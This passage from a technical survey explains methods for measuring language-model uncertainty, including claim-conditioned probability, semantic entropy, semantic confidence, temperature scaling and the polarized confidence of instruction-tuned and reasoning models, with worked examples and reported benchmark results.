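Sequence likelihood makes A the most certain answer, mainly because it is short. The average per token makes A the least certain, because the constant 3 in the line is divided by fewer tokens. After the correction, C is the most certain, followed by A and then B.

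For translation, fitting the line requires only a collection of outputs and their scores. In other tasks, however, length may be related to quality. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, longer solutions were wrong more often, so removing the whole effect of length would discard useful information. Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit a second line, $\hat{q} = \delta n + \gamma$, which predicts quality from length, and use $u - \hat{u} - \hat{q}$. Fitting the second line requires some answers whose quality is already known.

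The correction was evaluated with the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much average quality improves as the most uncertain outputs are discarded. The ratio is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. On translation, with quality judged by the COMET metric, the correction raised the ratio by 0.09 for sequence likelihood and by 0.05 for perplexity. On GSM8K, it raised the ratio by 0.09 for perplexity but not for sequence likelihood, perhaps because sequence likelihood already penalizes long answers, which are more often wrong on that task. A score based on word overlap between samples already depended little on length, and its ratio hardly changed on either task.

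The corrected score can be negative, so it can rank answers but is not a probability. The correction also does not account for wording, because answers of equal length receive the same correction whatever their tokens mean.

### Claim-conditioned probability

The methods described so far use only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, also look at the words it could have written instead. They note that a word may have a low probability because the model could have changed topic, used a synonym, or stated a conflicting fact. Only the last is a sign of a possible factual error.

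Their score, claim-conditioned probability, tries to isolate it. It relies on an entailment model, a small classifier that reads two texts and labels the first as implying the second, contradicting it or doing neither. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims and find the words in the answer that express each one. Fadeeva and colleagues used GPT-4 for this.
2. For each of those words, take the ten most probable words at that position, including the one the model wrote.
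3. Put each alternative in place of the original word and compare the two versions with the entailment model. The comparison uses only the part of the claim up to that word.
4. Divide the total probability of the words with the same meaning by the total for the words with the same meaning and the contradictory ones. Leave out the unrelated words.
5. Set the score of function words such as "was" and "in" to 1, and multiply the scores of all the words in the claim.

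For a word $w$, with $S$ as the set of words that have the same meaning, including $w$ itself, and $C$ as the set of contradictory ones, step 4 is

$$\text{CCP}(w) = \frac{\sum_{v \in S} p(v)}{\sum_{v \in S} p(v) + \sum_{v \in C} p(v)}$$

Suppose a model answers a question about Johannes Kepler with "Kepler was born in 1571", which is correct. The probabilities below are invented, and the table leaves out minor alternatives.

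| Word | Probability | Same meaning | Contradictory | Unrelated | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler | 0.55 | Johannes 0.40 | | | 1.00 |
| was | 0.70 | | | | 1.00 |
| born | 0.20 | | | a 0.45, appointed 0.05 | 1.00 |
| in | 0.50 | | | | 1.00 |
| 1571 | 0.32 | | 1572 0.05, 1570 0.03 | Germany 0.30, Weil 0.16 | 0.80 |

The sequence likelihood of the five words is 0.012, and the geometric mean of their probabilities is 0.42. The claim-conditioned probability is 0.80, because the only factual alternatives were two other years, and the chosen year had 0.32 of the 0.40 probability assigned to all three. "Germany" and "Weil", the start of the name of Kepler's birthplace, would have led to a statement about where he was born, so the calculation excludes them. If the model had spread the 0.40 evenly over four years, the score would have been 0.25.

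Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 100 famous people. FActScore, an automatic checker, labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by Wikipedia. The table gives the AUROC for English biographies written by four models, all now old.

| Model | Claim-conditioned probability | Sequence likelihood of the claim | Perplexity of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
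| Vicuna 13B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Jais 13B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Claim-conditioned probability had the highest score for every model, usually by about 0.06, but the scores were modest. The result for GPT-3.5 may be low partly because OpenAI's interface gave only five alternatives per token. Using five alternatives instead of ten lowered the score for Vicuna by 0.02.

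The automatic labels matched human labels on only 77% of the claims that people also checked. On a sample of 100 Vicuna claims that people labelled, claim-conditioned probability reached an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.67 for sequence likelihood and 0.72 for FActScore itself. The sample had only about 30 false claims, so the lead over FActScore could be due to chance. The method also came first in Chinese, Arabic and Russian, although in Chinese it was only 0.01 ahead of asking the model whether each claim was true.

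When Fadeeva and colleagues scored function words like any others, AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.63. When they gave the entailment model the whole sentence up to the word in question, AUROC fell to 0.59. The two versions then differed by only one word in a long text, and the model labelled many such pairs as having the same meaning. An entailment model with 22 million parameters did as well as one with 350 million.

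Multiplying the probabilities in the last step works well for short claims. But Müller, Popovič and colleagues found in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) that the product shrinks to near zero over whole long answers, whether or not they are correct.

### Later tests and a cheaper successor

In a later benchmark, *MUCH*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) found a smaller advantage. They collected 4,873 short answers in four languages from newer small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, and divided them into 20,751 claims. They adapted each method to these claims, which were often sentence fragments. Claim-conditioned probability had an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.746 for SAR's token weighting and 0.732 for plain token likelihood.

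These figures are still too low for reliable error detection. At a threshold where 80% of flagged claims are false, claim-conditioned probability finds fewer than a quarter of the false claims. It also added 124% to the time the models took to write the answers. Fadeeva and colleagues had measured an overhead of about 8% on their own set-up, not counting the time to extract the claims.

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, recognises contradictions with less computation by replacing the entailment model with statistics from Wikipedia. The method counts which tokens appear directly before and after each candidate. Tokens with similar neighbours can usually take each other's place in a sentence, so the method treats them as contradictory. In the paper's example, a model writes a price that begins "$1," and gives high probabilities to both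 "699" and "499". These tokens have similar neighbours, so the uncertainty score is high. When the alternatives are "an" and "the", the neighbours differ and the score stays low.

The new method added 5.6% to the writing time and needed no graphics processor. Claim-conditioned probability still had the best AUROC overall, but the new method was more precise in its most confident warnings. Its average precision was 78%, against 69% for claim-conditioned probability, over the range in which a method finds up to 20% of the false claims. The group chose its best settings on the same 698 human-labelled answers that produced these figures, so the figures may somewhat overstate how well all the methods perform. On 4,673 other answers, the chosen settings still offered a good balance of accuracy and speed.

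### The limits of a single answer

Every token probability in an answer depends on the tokens before it, including any mistakes. Suppose a model starts a sentence about Kepler and gives "German" a probability of 0.60 and "Austrian" 0.40. Sampling picks "Austrian", and the sentence continues "astronomer born in Graz", where "Graz" has a probability of 0.95. Claim-conditioned probability gives the false nationality a low score of 0.40, but it gives the false birthplace at least 0.95. If the model never names Graz after writing "German", only 38% of its answers with this opening would place his birth there. The alternatives at "Graz" don't show this because they all follow "Austrian". Reweighting or adjusting for length can't recover it either, because the probabilities along that one path don't contain the information.

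A model can also give a falsehood a high probability at every token, for example when nearly all its training text on a subject repeats a myth. The model then produces few alternatives that contradict the myth. In one example from Fadeeva and colleagues, the claim that Van Gogh was a pastor had a claim-conditioned probability of 0.86, although their annotators judged it false. In another, a claim about Heisenberg's appointment as director of the Max Planck Institute scored zero, although the annotators judged it true. Fadeeva and colleagues acknowledge that the method reflects only the model's internal state and that they cannot control whether a model was trained on false data. They did not test calibration, so a score of 0.86 does not mean that 86% of such claims are true.

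Sampling several complete answers would expose the disagreement about Graz, but not the myth if the model repeated it every time. Müller and colleagues list such shared errors among the cases where agreement between answers is unreliable.

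## Confidence over meanings instead of strings

If ten sampled answers to a question all name Paris in different words, the randomness of sampling affected the wording but not the choice of city. If the ten answers name four different cities, at least three of those cities are wrong. Semantic entropy measures how widely sampled answers vary in meaning, and it separates correct answers from incorrect ones better than entropy over strings does. Semantic confidence is the share of sampled answers with the most common meaning. It is well calibrated for base models that answer short questions directly.

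### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$, it equals $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability and highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

In the earlier example about the capital of France, the model divided its probability among five strings, three of which named Paris. The entropy over the five strings is 1.54 nats. Merging the three Paris strings gives probabilities of 0.60 for Paris, 0.30 for Lyon and 0.10 for Marseille, and the entropy falls to 0.90 nats. The difference is uncertainty about wording. A model that always named Paris, but divided its probability equally among three phrasings, would have an entropy of 1.10 nats over strings and zero over meanings.

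Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, named the entropy over meanings semantic entropy. Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so they estimate it from samples in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Ten is a common number.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if an entailment model finds that each implies the other. It reads each answer together with the question, because "Paris" on its own states nothing, while "Paris" as a reply to this question implies "The capital of France is Paris".
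3. Add up the probabilities of the answers $s$ in each semantic class $c$, and take the entropy of the totals:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x)$$

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed the method further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their length-normalised likelihoods need not add up to 1, so they rescale the class totals before taking the entropy. They also introduced a discrete version that counts answers instead of using token probabilities. If six of ten answers name Paris, three name Lyon and one names Marseille, the discrete semantic entropy is again 0.90 nats. Counting works even when a provider hides the token probabilities, and in their tests it performed about as well as the full method.

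### How well semantic entropy ranks answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of base models from 2022, on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. CoQA's questions are about a passage that the model can read. They counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer passed a fairly low threshold. The table shows their results for the largest model, which has 30 billion parameters, using ten samples per question.

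| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 50.6% | 82.3% |
| Average number of meanings, correct answers | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Average number of meanings, wrong answers | 3.89 | 1.77 |
| AUROC of the number of meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |

On TriviaQA, counting the different meanings among the sampled answers ranked answers almost as well as semantic entropy. On CoQA, the samples rarely had more than two meanings, so the count could distinguish few levels of uncertainty and the probabilities helped more. Semantic entropy outperformed length-normalised string entropy by a wider margin as the number of samples grew, because extra samples often repeat a meaning in new words.

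Farquhar and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The models answered 400 test questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia, biology, web searches, Wikipedia and simple arithmetic problems, with a full sentence for each answer. For each question, the researchers judged one answer generated at a temperature of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding, and estimated the uncertainty from ten more sampled at a temperature of 1. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of length-normalised strings. Showing the model its own sampled answers and asking whether the main one was true gave an AUROC of 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity gave 0.687.

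The models in both studies are now old, but the comparison is still informative. Semantic entropy used the same kind of samples as the entropy over strings, so much of the gain comes from grouping them by meaning. The AUROC of semantic entropy was also stable, staying between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might give the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, on one attempt and KRAS G12D on the next. Their tests also counted errors that a model makes every time, which semantic entropy cannot detect, so they regard their figures as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations.

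### From ranking to calibration

An entropy of 0.90 nats does not say how likely an answer is to be correct. It doesn't even always move with the share of the leading answer, as three invented sets of ten samples show:

| Answers in each semantic class | Semantic entropy | Semantic confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

Semantic entropy is lowest for the even split of the three, although only half of its answers agree. It can still rank answers well across a large dataset, where most differences in spread are bigger than these. But someone who wants a probability needs semantic confidence, which is 0.60 for the example about France.

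Kuhn and colleagues evaluated only ranking because, they argued, a Brier score would require the total probability of every possible wording of the correct answer, which nobody can compute for free text. Sampling can estimate that total, however, because the share of samples in a class approximates the combined probability of all its wordings, including those that were never sampled. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used this estimate to test whether semantic confidence is calibrated and proposed an explanation of when it should be.

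Their definition starts with a collapsing function $B$, which takes a question $x$ and an answer string $z$ and returns one of $K$ classes. For the question about France, $B$ would send "Paris" and "It's Paris" to the same class and "Lyon" to another. Applying $B$ to everything a model might write turns the model's distribution over strings into an induced distribution over classes:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

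Let $k^*$ be the class with the highest probability, and let $y$ be the correct answer. The model is B-confidence-calibrated if

$$P\bigl(B_x(y) = k^* \mid \pi_x(k^*) = c\bigr) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

This is the ordinary definition of calibration, applied to classes of answers.

The definition allows any choice of $B$. On a multiple-choice test, $B$ can extract the letter of the answer, which gives the calibration that earlier researchers measured on such tests. A model may be calibrated for one choice of $B$ and badly calibrated for another. The definition covers only the top class. Requiring the whole distribution over classes to be calibrated would be a much stronger condition, and with many possible answers it would take too much computation even to measure.

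### 70% confident but 60% accurate

Pretraining never shows a model which strings belong to the same class, so it is not obvious why semantic confidence should be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by showing how a miscalibrated model could be improved. Suppose that on some set of questions a model's semantic confidence is 70%, but its most common answer is correct only 60% of the time. Someone could improve the model by multiplying the probability of every string in the top class by 0.643 and rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1.

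| | Top class | All other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| After multiplying by 0.643 and by 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| After rescaling | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How often the correct answer is here | 60% | 40% |

Within each class the strings keep their relative probabilities, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" both become less likely in the same proportion. The average cross-entropy loss on these questions falls by

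$$0.6\log\frac{0.60}{0.70} + 0.4\log\frac{0.40}{0.30} \approx 0.023 \text{ nats}$$

A model that minimises this loss should already have made such an easy improvement. If it has made all improvements of this kind, Nakkiran and colleagues call it locally loss-optimal, meaning that no rule of the form "when semantic confidence is $c$, raise or lower the probability of the top class by this much" would reduce its loss further.

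The full explanation has three steps, with different support for each:

1. A model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated exactly when it is locally loss-optimal for these adjustments. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this for every model, every collapsing function and every set of questions. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated exactly when it is close to locally loss-optimal. The result carries over to language models the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues about relabelling a predictor's outputs.
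2. Pretraining leaves no improvement unused if the model could easily have learned it. This is an assumption. An earlier theorem supports a simplified version, in which a slightly larger network has the lowest loss that any network of its size can reach.
3. The adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict how its own answers will be distributed over classes. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a weaker statement, that a small additional computation can carry out the adjustments when such predictions are available. They do not prove that training would find this computation.

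The third step depends on the order in which a model writes, because an adjustment applies to whole answers but the model can only change the probability of the next token. Before the first token, it would have to predict that its answers will fall in the Paris class 70% of the time, since other confidence levels may need a different correction or none. It would also have to predict where each possible opening leads. If $g$ is the probability that an answer beginning with a certain token ends up in the Paris class, multiplying the probability of that class by 0.643 means multiplying the token's probability by $1 - 0.357g$, before rescaling. This factor is 0.643 for the opening "Paris" ($g = 1$), 1 for "Lyon" ($g = 0$), and 0.82 for "The", which leads to Paris half the time.

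The model only has to predict what it will answer, not which answer is correct, so one can check the condition without an answer key. Nakkiran and colleagues used the condition to predict which models would be calibrated. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Models trained on objectives other than cross-entropy need not be, because the link between calibration and loss no longer applies. Calibration should also fail when a model reasons step by step on a hard problem, since it cannot predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning.

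### Testing the explanation

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations. They used base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from four datasets with open-ended answers: GSM8K, TriviaQA, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics) and SimpleQA (factual questions selected to be hard for OpenAI's models of the time). Five worked examples in each prompt showed the model whether to answer in a word or short phrase, in a complete sentence or, for mathematics only, with written reasoning before the answer.

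For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, using up to 10,000 questions per dataset. For mathematics questions, a simple program could usually extract and compare the final numbers or expressions. For the other questions, a separate language model, Qwen3-14B, extracted a short answer from each full sentence and identified which answers agreed. The researchers measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

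Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a single word or a full sentence. The sentences are the stronger test because the examples in the prompt deliberately varied their phrasing, so the same answer appeared in many forms. Calibration had no visible relation to ability. Models with fewer than a billion parameters got far more questions wrong than the largest ones, but their semantic confidence was correspondingly lower. By contrast, Kadavath et al. and others had found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice tests.

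Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model with two models that other developers had built from it. One was trained only to imitate example answers, which uses the cross-entropy loss again. The other was trained further by direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of answers that judges preferred relative to rejected ones and is not a proper scoring rule. The preference-trained model was much worse calibrated than the other two. In the abstract of the paper's ICLR 2026 version, Nakkiran and colleagues write that instruction tuning in general breaks calibration. This comparison instead suggests that the training objective is responsible, although it covers only one family of models.

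They also tested the proposed cause more directly, by measuring how well a model can predict its own answers. The test used five Qwen2.5 base models and GSM8K. To each model they added a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be trained while the original weights stay fixed. They trained the adapter to read a question and immediately give the final answer that the original model would have reached, right or wrong, using 50 sampled answers per question. They then compared the adapter's predictions with the original model's answers on 2,000 new questions:

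$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p_{\text{adapter}}(B_x(z) \mid x)\bigr]}_{\text{adapter's loss}} \;-\; \underbrace{H(\pi_x)}_{\text{semantic entropy}}$$

Both terms are averages over the questions. Semantic entropy is the lowest loss that any predictor of the model's answers could reach, so a gap of zero means that no predictor could do better.

With three answer styles, this gave 15 combinations of model and style. Combinations with a small gap also had a small calibration error. Both were large when models wrote out their reasoning and when the smallest model answered in sentences. The smallest model's result is useful evidence because a base model answering directly would normally be calibrated, and the adapter correctly identified this exception. All the other large gaps come from written reasoning, so the test provides less evidence about differences among direct answers.

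### Why models that reason can be underconfident

Base models were underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems. Their most common answer was correct at a higher rate than its share of the samples. The same models were calibrated on the same datasets when they answered immediately, so the subject matter did not cause the underconfidence.

The underconfidence comes from taking a majority vote, which is strictly a plurality vote because the winning answer may have less than half of the samples. Suppose that 30 of 50 sampled solutions to a problem reach the correct answer, and the other 20 are split evenly among ten wrong answers. The correct answer wins, but its semantic confidence is only 0.60. If most problems look like this, the winner is correct on almost all of them, and a reliability diagram shows an accuracy near 100% at a confidence of 60%. Nakkiran and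 colleagues describe this pattern on GSM8K.

In this example, 0.60 is exactly the chance that a randomly drawn solution is correct. The share of agreeing samples is therefore a good estimate of the chance that a single attempt is correct, but it underestimates the chance that the answer that wins the vote is correct. Someone who uses the share to judge the winning answer will reject many good answers.

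Training does not remove the mismatch because the model would have to correct it before working out the answer. If a base model answered directly and its top class had a probability of 0.60 but was nearly always correct, raising the probability of that class would lower the loss, and the model could start doing so at the first token. With written reasoning, the first token begins a calculation. To raise the probability of all solutions that end in 72, the model would have to predict, before any of the working, that most solutions will end in 72.

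Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2. Reasoning therefore has no fixed effect on calibration, and later studies of tuned and reasoning models report both overconfidence and underconfidence.

### Choosing the sampling temperature

Semantic confidence depends on the sampling temperature, because repeated answers disagree more often at higher temperatures. For base models, a temperature of 1 samples from the distribution that pretraining optimised. Instruction-tuned models have no such natural setting, and researchers chose different temperatures. Kuhn and colleagues found that 0.5 ranked answers best for their models, balancing the accuracy of low temperatures with the variety of high ones. Farquhar and colleagues used 1.

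Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*, proposed fitting the temperature instead, as Guo and colleagues had done for image classifiers. They used questions with known answers to find the single temperature at which the model's token probabilities give the lowest loss on those answers, then sampled at that temperature. The fit doesn't use meanings, so any benefit for semantic confidence has to come from adjusting the token probabilities.

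In a larger study, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found that it does. They tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA, on Natural Questions (real queries to Google) and on SQuAD, where the model sees a passage that contains the answer. They compared the fitted temperature with two more flexible corrections. Platt scaling learns a separate multiplier and shift for the logit of each token in the vocabulary, and adaptive scaling uses a small network to choose a new temperature at every position. The table gives the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy for Qwen2.5-7B, with ten samples per question.

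| Sampling method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.766 | 0.693 | 0.569 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.834 | 0.749 | 0.666 |
| Platt scaling | 0.839 | 0.746 | 0.665 |
| Adaptive temperature | 0.843 | 0.759 | 0.579 |
| One fitted temperature | 0.853 | 0.769 | 0.780 |

Part of the fitted temperature's lead comes from how they scored the answers. They judged the most common meaning among the samples, so changing the temperature could also change which answer they judged. When they judged a greedily decoded answer instead, the fitted temperature still came first on all three datasets, but its lead over 0.5 on SQuAD shrank from 0.11 to 0.05. With some other ways of computing the class probabilities, a fixed temperature of 0.5 did slightly better on Natural Questions.

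Calibration also improved on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where the uncorrected models were poorly calibrated. On SQuAD they were already well calibrated, and the gain was mostly in ranking. Lamb and colleagues tried seven formulas for semantic confidence, including plain counting and sums of length-normalised likelihoods, and found that the formula mattered less than the calibration method.

A single temperature does better than a network that sets a separate temperature for every token. Lamb and colleagues attribute this to filler words. Most tokens carry little meaning, so a flexible method can lower its loss by fitting those, whereas one shared temperature has to suit the whole answer. Unlike Platt scaling, a single temperature also never changes which of two tokens is more probable. The method needs a set of questions with known answers and access to the model's logits. Their test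 of correctness was also lenient, since they drew up to four answers from the most common class and accepted the class if any of them matched the reference.

### Mapping phrases to a reference posterior

In some applications, one could calculate the right confidence from the evidence. For example, a patient's record may support a 51% probability of an urgent condition. Statisticians call a probability conditional on the evidence a posterior. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, tries to recover this posterior from the probabilities a model gives to phrases.

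The user first fixes the possible states and the phrases that express each one. In Dixon's example, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, so the urgent state gets 0.60. "Routine follow-up" gets 0.25, "insufficient information" 0.10, and all other text 0.05. Rewording the prompt might change the probabilities of the two urgent phrases to 0.20 and 0.40, but their total would still be 0.60. The listed states cover 0.95 of the probability, and dividing each state's share by 0.95 gives 0.63 for urgent, 0.26 for routine and 0.11 for insufficient information.

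Dixon converts these figures into a posterior estimate with a separate calibration map, fitted on cases whose posterior is known. In the example, the result is 0.51, 0.48 and 0.01. The map is a linear transformation of the log ratios between states, such as $\log(0.63/0.11)$, chosen to bring them as close as possible to the log ratios in the known posteriors.

The coverage of the phrase list matters because dividing by a small total magnifies errors. Let $e$ be the combined error from assigning phrases to the wrong state and from measuring their probabilities. If the phrases for the states have a total probability of at least $m_0$, the errors in the normalised probabilities add up to at most $2e/m_0$ over all the states. With $e = 0.03$, this bound is 0.075 when the phrases cover 80% of the probability and 0.30 when they cover 20%.

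Dixon tested the map on two small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, using simulated cases with three states and exactly known posteriors. After fitting it on 240 cases, he applied it to 100 new ones. The average Jensen–Shannon error, a distance that is zero for identical distributions, was about 0.04 for both models. Regions built to contain the true posterior 90% of the time did so in 94% of the new cases for one model and 90% for the other.

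The entropies show most clearly why the map is needed. Before calibration, the entropy of the phrase probabilities had almost no correlation with the entropy of the true posterior ($r \approx -0.001$). After calibration, the correlation was 0.74. A wide spread over phrases therefore need not reflect weak evidence. This does not contradict the results on trivia, where semantic entropy ranks answers by whether they are correct.

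In another experiment, the models read 200 short market reports and chose between four states, such as "risk-on" and "risk-off". Choosing by phrase probability gave the reference state 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for stated confidence, the percentages the models wrote when asked. Phrase probabilities also had a Brier score 0.14 lower.

Rewording the prompt had little effect in a small test of 24 cases. The results stayed within a preset margin in 94% of comparisons for one model and 100% for the other. But putting the evidence before the definitions of the states lowered these rates to 71% and 81%, although the information was the same. The calibration is therefore specific to a particular model and prompt layout. The method also requires both a short list of states and a set of cases with known posteriors, which open-ended questions rarely provide.

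### Shared errors, grouping and cost

A model can be well calibrated on average and still have a semantic confidence of 100% in a myth, if it repeats the myth in every sample. A few such myths barely affect the accuracy across thousands of trivia questions with a confidence near 100%, but on a test of popular misconceptions, such myths could make up most of the answers. TruthfulQA is a test of this kind, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be miscalibrated on it because their theory covers only questions that resemble the training data as a whole.

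All these scores also depend on the model that groups the answers. Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, and it was right for 92.7% on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Some of the remaining cases have no clear solution. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date implies the year, but the year does not imply the full date, so the two-way test put them in different classes and the score showed uncertainty where there was hardly any. The opposite mistake, merging conflicting answers, makes a model look more confident than it is. Dixon points out that repeating the measurement can't expose a wrong grouping, because the same rule makes the same mistake each time.

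Sampling takes most of the computation, since generating ten answers takes about ten times as much as generating one. Comparing them adds less, because ten answers form at most 45 pairs and an entailment model is small. Using fewer samples makes the estimate noisier and biases it upwards. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. The true semantic confidence is 0.50, but one answer usually appears more often by chance, and the more common answer's share averages 0.62 with ten samples and 0.56 with fifty. This bias may partly explain why Lamb and colleagues found that calibration improved with more samples, though little beyond about ten, while ranking hardly changed.

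Grouping also assumes that each answer has one main meaning. If two paragraphs about the same person agree on the birthplace but disagree on the birth date and mention different jobs, no single class describes either of them. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by applying semantic entropy to separate claims. Lamb and colleagues kept to short answers because calibration is harder to define when an answer is only partly correct.

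## How instruction tuning and reasoning change confidence

Further training often makes a well-calibrated base model less calibrated on multiple-choice questions. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that Anthropic's base models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on such questions. They also looked briefly at versions trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. Those versions seemed badly calibrated, although raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed two reliability diagrams for the same part of MMLU. The base model's points lay close to the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. After further training, the points lay well away from it, and the ECE rose to 0.074. Both versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a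 set of exams, so the training had not made the model worse at choosing answers. OpenAI did not explain why calibration got worse.

### Polarized probabilities

Müller and colleagues repeated the comparison on about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, including base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models. The models answered each of 25,316 multiple-choice questions with a single letter. The questions ranged from MMLU to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web. The researchers measured confidence as the answer letter's probability divided by the total probability of all four letters.

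Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one answer letter, whatever the question. Müller and colleagues call this polarization. Mistral's models were the main exception. A polarized model's scores barely vary, so they can't help anyone decide which answers to check. With ordinary overconfidence, scores are too high but can still vary from question to question.

ECE can hide the problem, as it did with the flat score in the ten-answer example. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.99 has an ECE of 0.04 on a test where it gets 95% right, and 0.49 on a test where it gets 50% right.

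Temperature rescaling works on overconfident scores but not on fully polarized ones. With two options, confidence is $1/(1+e^{-m/T})$, where $m$ is the margin between their logits and $T$ is the temperature. The margins below are invented.

| Model | Question | Margin | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | easy | 5.0 | 0.99 | 0.88 ($T=2.5$) |
| Overconfident | hard | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.73 ($T=2.5$) |
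| Polarized | easy | 20 | 1.00 | 0.88 ($T=10$) |
| Polarized | hard | 20 | 1.00 | 0.88 ($T=10$) |

A higher temperature brings the polarized model's confidence down, but by the same amount for both questions, so rescaling still can't separate them.

Real margins are never exactly equal, but Müller and colleagues argue that when margins are this large, the differences between them are mostly noise. They did not test this by trying other temperatures. Scores very close to 1 can still be informative, as in the ten-answer example, where the inflated score ranked the answers perfectly. It is therefore worth measuring the AUROC of a polarized model's scores before giving up on them.

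### Two kinds of reasoning model

Reasoning models are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. Müller and colleagues measured the probability of the answer letter that came after this reasoning. It was again polarized for OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral. These models settled on one option early, and once a text has argued for B, the letter B is almost certain to follow. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 wrote much more, comparing several options and expressing doubt about them. Their final probabilities stayed more spread out, and they were calibrated about as well as their corresponding base models, or better.

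The models split by the company that made them, not by size or architecture. Müller and colleagues suspect that training methods explain the split, but they could not test this because the companies do not disclose enough about them. The evidence on Magistral is weaker because the model almost never finished its reasoning, so the researchers cut the text off and added a sentence telling it to answer with a letter. The DeepSeek models were Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, not the full R1.

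### Four confidence scores for long answers

In a second experiment, Müller and colleagues tested scores for complete written solutions. Twelve instruction-tuned and reasoning models each answered every prompt ten times, producing 685,000 responses to questions from seven datasets, mostly in science and mathematics. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA. The researchers applied all four scores to the same responses, so differences between the scores could not come from differences in the answers.

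The first was stated confidence. After each answer, the model gave a probability that the answer was correct. Most models used only a few values, nearly all high, and for instruction-tuned models these values had no visible relation to accuracy. The gpt-oss models did somewhat better on the hardest questions.

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), a confidence score for a proposed answer. The prompt shows the model the question and the answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). Without worked examples, Anthropic's base models gave poorly calibrated scores, usually near 50%. Twenty examples made the scores reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for programs and worked mathematics than for short answers.

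On the newer models, P(True) was usually close to 1 and had no meaningful relation to accuracy. P(True) is the probability of a letter, so polarization affects it directly. Müller and colleagues left base models out of this experiment because those models could not follow the task well enough, so the results do not show whether P(True) fails on them.

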